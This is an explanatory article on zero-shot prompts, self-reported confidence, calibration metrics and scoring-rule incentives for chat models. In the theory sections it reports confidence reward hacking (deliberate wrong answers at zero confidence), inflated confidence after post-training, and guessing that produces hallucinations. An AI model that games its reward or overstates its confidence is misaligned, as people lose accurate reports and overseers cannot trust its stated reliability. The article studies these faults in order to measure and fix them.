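# Zero-shot question prompts for chat models: wording, output format and self-reported confidence

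## The parts of a zero-shot question prompt and how its answers are scored

A zero-shot prompt gives a language model a task and a question but no solved examples. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT or Claude writes one, and programmers write them when they build a model into software. Programmers often want the reply in a fixed format that a program can read, very often JSON (a plain-text notation for named fields and their values). They often also want a number for how likely the answer is to be right, so that a bank or a clinic, for example, could act on the high-confidence answers and send the doubtful ones to a person.

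The model writes its confidence number, which papers call verbalized or self-reported confidence, the same way it writes the rest of the reply. This process does not guarantee that answers marked 90 are right nine times in ten, or even that they are right more often than answers marked 60. Their accuracy has to be measured, and the result depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### What a chat model receives

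A language model continues text one token at a time. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. A chat model, which is further trained to reply to a user's messages, works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, emphasizes that a conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, like any other text.

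Every message in a conversation has a role. The system message comes first and carries standing instructions, which the person chatting usually does not see. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions the date and time as typical contents. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. Code called the chat template joins the messages into one sequence and adds special tokens that mark each message's start, end and role. It then adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes the message.

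Chat models do drastically worse with the wrong markers, according to a Hugging Face guide. The correct markers differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that were built from the same base model. If the programmer leaves off the final opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The programmer can also write the first characters of the reply, such as an opening brace and the name of the first field, so that the model continues from the middle of a JSON object.

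The prompt in a paper's appendix is often only part of the text that the model continues, so two studies with the same published prompt may have given their models different inputs. Someone who runs an open model can print out the full text, but a customer of a commercial service cannot, because providers, as Lambert notes, place their own instructions above the customer's system message and do not always reveal them.

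### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples, which are questions of the same kind with their right answers, before the new question. Lambert says there are usually three to eight examples, sometimes more. They show the model both what the task is and what a reply should look like. In a zero-shot prompt, the writer has to explain both in words. Many zero-shot prompts include a template for the reply, with field names and blanks, but this doesn't count as an example because it contains no solved question.

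Early models needed examples in the prompt because a base model has only learned to predict text. It may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, since the text could be a list of quiz questions. In instruction training, developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and replies. They normally grade only its predictions of the reply, so that it learns to answer requests rather than write them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a model on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions, then tested it on types of task left out of the training. With no examples in the prompt for either model, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Today's chat models have all had this kind of training, and people ordinarily ask them questions without giving examples.

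### A complete prompt

A typical zero-shot question prompt with a format and a confidence request, sent as a single user message, might run like this:

```
Answer the question below.

Question: Which country has the most time zones, counting
its overseas territories?

Reason briefly, step by step. Then give your final answer and
your confidence that this answer is correct.

Confidence is a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means
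no confidence at all and 100 means absolute certainty.

Reply only with a JSON object in this form:
{"reasoning": "<your reasoning>",
 "answer": "<name of the country>",
 "confidence": <whole number from 0 to 100>}
```

The correct answer is France, which has twelve time zones. Russia, which has eleven, is the tempting wrong answer. A usable reply would be a single object with a sentence or two about territories in the first field, "France" in the second and a number such as 90 in the third.

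Each line of this prompt settles something that another writer might have settled differently, and few papers discuss all of these decisions.

**The instruction line** gives the task. Here it is as plain as possible. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026), a study of sorting texts into categories, uses more detailed instructions. The system message assigns the model the role of an expert in the relevant field, requests brevity, and specifies the format and the permitted labels. The user message gives the goal, the text to classify and a closing reminder of the format. Both designs are zero-shot prompts, despite having almost no wording in common.

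**The question** can be worded in ways that change which answer is right. Without the phrase about overseas territories, most people would mark "Russia" as correct. Other rewordings don't change the right answer, but they can still change the model's reply because they change the tokens from which the model computes it.

**The request for reasoning** lets the model work through the question before it answers. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a model that has just listed French Polynesia, Réunion and Guadeloupe can use the list when it reaches the answer field. The request has mattered somewhat less since reasoning models arrived at the end of 2024. As Lambert describes, these models produce a long stretch of reasoning before every reply, without needing a phrase such as "think step by step". With such a model, the reasoning field holds a second, shorter account of work the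 model has largely done already. Cook and Song instead tell the model to give no reasoning. Their prompts for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, start the model's turn with an empty thinking section, so that it gives the label or the confidence straight away.

**The order of the fields** decides what the confidence can depend on. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the difference as two conditional probabilities. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A number that the model gives before it has reasoned or answered can at best estimate

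$$P(y = 1 \mid x),$$

the chance that the model will get this question right at all. A number that comes last can estimate

$$P(y = 1 \mid x, z, a),$$

the chance that this particular answer, reached in this particular way, is right. The two can differ a lot. A model might get the time-zone question right in six attempts out of ten, and yet one attempt may contain a careful count of territories and another a guess. Only confidence in the last place can separate those two attempts. Reasoning models add a complication, because their working comes before the first field of the JSON object. If a prompt for such a model simply moves the confidence field to the front, the number still comes after the working. Finlay and colleagues avoid this by having the model state its first number before the working begins.

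**The scale** has a range, a step size and labels at its ends. The labels in the time-zone prompt follow the template in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which also requires a whole number because some replies otherwise say "around 90" or "85–90", which a program cannot score. Labels of this kind are ambiguous. A model that picks blindly among four options could fairly report 0, meaning that it has no confidence in its pick, but the pick will be right a quarter of the time, and the usual scoring treats 0 as "certainly wrong". Published prompts differ on this point. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of questions about images, labels 0 as "very unsure" and requests a number for every option, not just the chosen one. *PIE* (2025) prints one prompt that requests a confidence level from 0% to 100% without labels, and another that requests the probability that a guess is correct. Only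 this last wording names the quantity that the scoring formulas assume.

**The number of calls** also differs between the two prompts in *PIE*. In the first, the model gives its answer and its confidence together. In the second, it gives only the probabilities of guesses it has already made. One call is cheaper, but the request for confidence is then part of the text from which the model produces its answer, and it may affect that answer. Two calls prevent this, but the writer must then decide whether the second prompt presents the answer as the model's own or as someone else's. Cook and Song present a label as the work of a human-sounding "annotator" when they want a verdict on it.

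**The JSON object** lets a program read the reply. Models do not always follow the format, so researchers need a rule for replies that break it. Cook and Song count an unreadable reply as a wrong answer and record a missing confidence as 100%. Dai and Wang drop replies that break the format. If 10 of 100 replies are unreadable and 72 of the other 90 are correct, accuracy is 72% under the first rule and 80% under the second. A developer can prevent most failures with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

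### Scoring the answers

Scoring a reply requires only a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer is correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. For short answers, the verdict usually comes from exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a reference. If the reference is "France", the program will reject "the French Republic" unless someone has listed it in advance as an acceptable answer, and the mistake affects every later measure.

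Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, divided by 100, and $y_i$ for the verdict, 1 or 0. With $N$ answers, accuracy is the share that are correct:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Accuracy ignores the confidence altogether. Two different properties of the confidence interest researchers.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

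$$P(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that it states, so that its answers at 80 are right 80% of the time. This is a property of a whole set of answers. No single answer can show that a model is well or badly calibrated, since an answer at 80 that turns out wrong is just what one should sometimes see.

The second is discrimination, which measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Only the order of the numbers matters. A model that gave 12 to every correct answer and 11 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated.

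The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. Zero is the best value. Ten equal-width bins are a common choice and are Dai and Wang's default.

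The choice of bins can change ECE. For example, a model might give four answers at 60% confidence, all correct, and four at 90%, two of them correct. If the two groups are in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.40 in each, so ECE is 0.40. If all eight answers are in one wide bin, accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75, so ECE is zero because the underconfident answers cancel out the overconfident ones. The choice of bins especially matters for self-reported confidence when a model uses only a few round numbers, because a small shift in one boundary can then move a large share of the answers into a different bin.

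The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and verdict:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 95 adds about 0.90 to the sum, while one given with a confidence of 60 adds 0.36, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes that the score reflects calibration and discrimination together. It also depends on accuracy, so it is a good overall measure but a poor way to tell which of the three caused a bad result.

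For discrimination alone, researchers use AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph that one can safely ignore. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the measure as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. With a tie counting as half a win, the formula is

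$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $p^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Ties are a detail in many applications of AUROC. They matter here, because a model that writes 95 most of the time produces a great many of them.

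### Ten answers by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives seven answers a confidence of 95, and five of the seven are correct. It gives the other three a confidence of 60, and one of them is correct.

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. The mean confidence is (7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.845, so the model is overconfident by 0.245.

To calculate ECE, each stated confidence value gets its own bin. The answers at 95 have an accuracy of 5/7, or 0.714, and a gap of 0.236. The answers at 60 have an accuracy of 1/3 and a gap of 0.267. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.236 + 0.3 × 0.267, or about 0.245. This equals the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, which is always the case when every bin errs in the same direction.

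For the Brier score, the five correct answers at 95 contribute 0.0025 each, the two wrong ones at 95 contribute 0.9025 each, the correct one at 60 contributes 0.16, and the two wrong ones at 60 contribute 0.36 each. The sum is 2.70 and the mean is about 0.27. The two wrong answers at 95 account for about two-thirds of the sum.

AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. In ten pairs the correct answer has a confidence of 95 and the wrong one 60, which counts as a win. In two pairs the values are reversed, which counts as a loss. The remaining twelve pairs are ties and count as half a win each, so the AUROC is 16/24, or about 0.67.

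If the model gives the same ten answers but states 60 every time, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly and ECE falls to zero. The Brier score also improves, to 0.24. But the stated confidence is now useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy earns a perfect ECE while treating right and wrong answers alike.

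A third version keeps the model's two confidence levels but replaces each with the accuracy of the answers given at that level, so 95 becomes 71 and 60 becomes 33.

| Confidence stated | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or 60 | 0.60 | 0.845 | 0.245 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| always 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 71 or 33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | about 0 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

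The change removes nearly all the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. The Brier score shows why, because it can be split, as *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions, into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and does not depend on the stated confidence. For the original numbers, miscalibration adds 0.06 to the score, and resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs between the two confidence levels, subtracts 0.03. Stating 60 every time removes both the miscalibration and the resolution, while the corrected numbers remove only the miscalibration.

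There is disagreement over whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That is surely correct for a person who reads "95" on a screen. But a company with a few thousand graded answers can fix the calibration afterwards with a conversion table like the one above, at least for questions that resemble the graded ones. The table can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when the model has given both a 95, so poor discrimination is the more serious fault for the company.

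Ten answers are far too few to judge a model. If one more of the seven answers with a stated confidence of 95 had been correct, ECE would have dropped to 0.145 and AUROC would have risen to 0.76.

### Other sources of a confidence number

The formulas work with any number between 0 and 1, and asking the model to state its confidence is only one way to get one. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer as it produced them. To measure P(True), the researcher uses a further prompt that shows the model a question with an answer and asks whether the answer is true, then usually reads off the probability of the token "true". To measure sample agreement, the researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of repeated answers that match the first.

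## Theory: when a model has reason to report its confidence honestly

The Brier score measures a finished set of answers, but developers can also use it as an incentive by rewarding a model in training for a low score. The reward then depends on the confidence number the model reports, and one can work out which number brings the highest reward. Here, a number is honest if it equals the probability that the answer is correct.

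### Scoring rules that favor an honest number

Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports a confidence of $q$. The loss is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is correct and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap is zero only when $q = p$. With $p = 0.6$, an honest report of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24. A report of 0.95 has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36. Understating the probability by the same 0.35, with a report of 0.25, gives the same average penalty.

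A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability. The logarithmic score, with a loss of $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, so a wrong answer at 100% confidence gives an infinite loss. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the loss is the distance between the confidence and the verdict, then at $p = 0.6$ an honest report has an expected loss of 0.48 and a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

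A reward based only on accuracy does not penalize a model for misreporting its confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.6 whether it writes 0, 60 or 95. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, class such a reward as only weakly proper, meaning that an honest report scores as well as any other but no better. Even slight pressure from elsewhere in training can then determine which number the model writes.

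### Accuracy grading and the stated threshold

Accuracy grading also affects whether a model answers at all. On most benchmarks "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 guess at someone's birthday, has a higher expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep stating plausible falsehoods after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Developers judge their models by benchmark scores, which favor guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks covered in the paper, including Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers only as right or wrong.

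OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Developers can still act against this incentive to guess, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy.

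As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule into the prompt, with an explicit confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At $t = 0$ the penalty disappears and the rule is ordinary accuracy.

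The threshold calls for a decision instead of a number, but a model's decisions at several thresholds narrow down its confidence. A model that answers a question at 0.5 and declines it at 0.75 has in effect reported a confidence between the two. Stating the threshold also avoids a problem with hidden penalties. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may both be acting sensibly for different stakes, and the grader's choice of penalty decides which of them looks better. An obvious objection, acknowledged in the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

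### Whether models obey the threshold

That version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes a test of four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In this wording of the rule, abstaining earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns nothing, which gives the same incentives. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, so the stated rule influenced them. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a program that declines every question, because they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

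Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had GPT-4o and three open models choose an answer, rate their confidence and then give the answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. They found that the models used their confidence to decide when to abstain. But the models' decisions did not match the threshold. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, according to a summary by Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so a random guess would have been right 25% of the time.

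In Moon's own experiments, which used smaller open models, the remedy did much worse. The main set is twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of post-training. They answered 500 short factual questions under the 2026 wording of the rule. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

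| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line about the reply format changed abstention by about 70 percentage points. Changing the threshold had little effect, and without the line a stricter threshold led to slightly fewer abstentions. Someone who tested only one threshold, with that line included, would have seen over 90% abstention and could easily have concluded that the models were being careful.

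The second row could be flat even if the models followed the rule, because a model that put its chances below 50% on nearly every question would abstain at all three thresholds. To separate a poor estimate of $p$ from a failure to use it, Moon showed the models their own answer to a question, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, at 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, but their abstentions on ordinary questions still rose by only about three points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

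Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon had the models answer every question, measured P(True) for each answer, used graded answers to convert it to a probability, and kept the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct, and it outscored the prompt with the reply line for all twelve versions. However, it depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the test questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method scored worse at 0.75 than declining every question.

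The large models in these studies changed their behavior when the prompt stated a threshold, but they did not keep to it. The small models' behavior barely changed. A developer who needs a particular error rate should not rely on a sentence in the prompt to get it.

### Why text prediction does not calibrate the written number

The first stage of a model's training, text prediction, uses a proper scoring rule called the logarithmic score. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a certain kind of passage continues with "yes" 60% of the time and with "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.23, and one that gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. Training therefore pushes token probabilities toward the real frequencies.

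Most passages occur only once, so Kalai and colleagues make the argument for groups of texts. One such group is all the texts to which the model gives more than some cutoff probability. If the model produces texts from this group more often than they occur in the training data, scaling down all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. Good training should already have made such a simple correction. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

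Text prediction gives a model reason to calibrate the probabilities it assigns to words, but not the confidence numbers it writes in a reply. If people follow "How sure are you?" with "95%" in three passages out of ten, the model learns to write "95%" with a probability of about 0.3. That probability is calibrated, but the 95% need not be, because the loss does not depend on whether the model's own answer was right. The people who wrote those passages also knew different things from the model, so even a perfect imitation of careful writers would not give the right numbers.

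### How post-training can inflate confidence

Much post-training rewards whole replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model favors replies that sound confident, whether or not they are right, the chat model scores higher by reporting a confidence of 95 than one of 60. Training would then inflate the reported confidence without making any answer worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models that started out well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

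Moon measured a related change during post-training in four open models, which had first learned to imitate example replies and then gone through preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Moon used token probabilities, not written numbers, to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence rose in all four models during preference optimization, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy stayed almost the same. A single correction that flattened all the probabilities removed most of the difference, so preference optimization seems mainly to have made the probabilities more extreme without changing how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

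Reasoning models are usually trained with a different reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't involve a reward model, so overconfidence here cannot come from a reward model scoring confident prose higher. But the reward again depends only on accuracy, so the model can state any confidence without changing its reward.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

If missing incentives are part of the problem, a proper scoring rule in the training reward should help. A Brier reward by itself has an unwelcome solution, however. The honest report for an answer with $p = 0.6$ has an expected loss of 0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no loss at all. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding the ordinary reward for correctness. With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

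$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

and its expected value works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. At $p = 0.6$, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.36, while deliberate failure scores 0.

The balance between the two terms matters. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest attempt is worth $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when the model's chance of being right is below one half, so deliberate failure becomes the better choice. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since an honest attempt at $p = 0.6$ is worth about −0.07 even with the reward for correctness added. Tan and colleagues call this deliberate failure confidence reward hacking and found that it can occur on practical datasets when the reward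 permits it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also uses a logarithmic reward, but applies it to the confidence in an answer the model has already given, so the model can choose only the confidence.

Tan and colleagues also proved that this kind of reward can be built from the threshold quiz. A confidence of 0.7 can stand for a decision to answer at every threshold below 0.7 and to abstain at every higher one. Adding up the quiz's points over all thresholds $t$, with any positive weighting that keeps the sum finite, gives a reward that the model maximizes by giving its best answer and reporting its confidence honestly. With the weight $2(1-t)$, the sum is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

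They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would face real uncertainty. The last column of the table is the average for six other question sets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
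|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

In the second row, ECE equals the error rate and AUROC is at chance, as they would be for a model that writes 100% every time. The base model's written numbers were already far too high, as one would expect if text prediction doesn't calibrate them. With the Brier term, the calibration error on HotpotQA nearly vanished, while accuracy fell by about one point.

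In this experiment, the reward accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration, and the prompt for little of it. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, using the same instructions as for the other model, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis.

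The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar questions. The ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but it was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The incentive applied only to the training questions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will report its confidence honestly on others. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same basic reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

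### A pre-registered failure on Gemma 3 4B

A simpler approach is to train the model to imitate good confidence numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, after preregistering the method and success criteria. Before training, the model gave its top confidence to 97.7% of its answers on trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached up to 0.837, so the activations contained information about the model's errors that its written confidence did not convey.

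To set the targets, Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted the correct answers. Questions with no correct answers got a target of 5%, those with ten got 95%, and the rest got targets in between. This resembles sample agreement but requires an answer key. Following the registered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The remaining examples mostly taught the model to write 95%, which it already did. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, a result for which the plan required stopping.

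After seeing the failure, Cacioli changed the training to use all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model that received the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so practice in writing numbers doesn't explain the gain. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Of the answers it marked 95%, 77.1% were correct, and of those it marked 5%, 22.3% were correct. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but the numbers it gave both groups were too extreme. Its accuracy was again more than seven points lower than before training.

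The two extreme values may come from imitation. About 85% of the questions had produced either no correct answers or ten, so most targets were 5% or 95%. A model trained on such targets can become 77% likely to write "95%", and if it always writes the more likely number, it will report 95% instead of 77%. *ConfTuner* (2025) addresses this by applying the Brier score to the model's probabilities for the possible confidence tokens. The model then minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on the token closest to its true chance of being correct. Cacioli's rescue is one exploratory result on one small model, so it mainly supports the modest lesson that a model cannot learn when to write a low number from examples that contain hardly any low numbers.

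Training on thresholds had a similar weakness, in that the model's caution became tied to the wording of the training prompts. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards it answered 31% of the questions at 0.5. At 0.3, which was not used in training, it should have answered at least as many, but it answered only 17%. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words." raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

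### What an incentive leaves open

The derivations identify the report that earns the most on average. They don't establish that a model has a good estimate of $p$, a point that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes about the threshold rule. They also don't establish that training has found the best report, or that a model will apply what it learned to new questions. Users of a commercial model usually don't know which rewards its developer used, so they can't infer from a proper scoring rule, or from the lack of one, whether a reported confidence of 90 means a 90% chance of being correct.

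## Controlled experiments on the wording of the question

Moon could attribute the jump in abstention to one added line about the reply's format because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Other researchers use the same design to study wording in general. They take questions with known answers, write several prompts that ask for the same thing, give the same model every question with each prompt, and compare the verdicts question by question.

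Comparing only the average accuracies can hide a lot. Suppose a model answers four questions with two different wordings and gets two right each time. If it gets the same two right, the wording made no difference. If the two it gets right with one wording are the two it gets wrong with the other, every verdict has changed, although accuracy is still 50%. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tell these cases apart by splitting the variance of the verdicts. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings with which the model gets question $i$ right, then

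$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the verdicts change with the wording. The terms are 0.25 and 0 when the model gets the same two questions right with each wording, and 0 and 0.25 when every verdict changes.

Running each prompt only once can also mislead, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from Wharton's Generative AI Labs, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond 100 times each per prompt, at the lowest randomness setting. The share of questions it got right every time was 18 percentage points lower than the share it got right in most attempts. With only one run each, even two identical prompts would produce different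 verdicts on some questions. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their second term as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### Findings from 2022 and 2023

Papers on wording still regularly cite two older results. Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after arithmetic word problems, and a GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The exact words mattered, as accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", according to a table reprinted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The general phrase needed no examples, but it often helped less than a prompt written by hand for the task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

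*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. That maximum came from open models with few-shot prompts, as *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes, so it is weak evidence about how a current chat model responds to a zero-shot question.

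### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity came from the way researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question sets with 12 prompt templates each. One common method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options without letting the model write a reply. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma 2 wrote its replies and another model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point.

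Human graders then checked the replies to 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording matters little, which is fair for average accuracy. The result is less reassuring for someone asking a single question, because the verdict differed between templates for 27% of all questions and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

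Unreadable replies don't explain every difference between scoring methods. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge whether products matched a search query. Fine-tuning appeared to make the model more sensitive to paraphrases when it was scored on its written labels, but not when it was scored on the probabilities of the two labels. More than 99.8% of the written labels were valid.

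Leading models remain sensitive to some changes in wording. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice sets. The worst change to individual words, such as typos or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. These figures overstate the typical effect because they are based on the worst variant for each set, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

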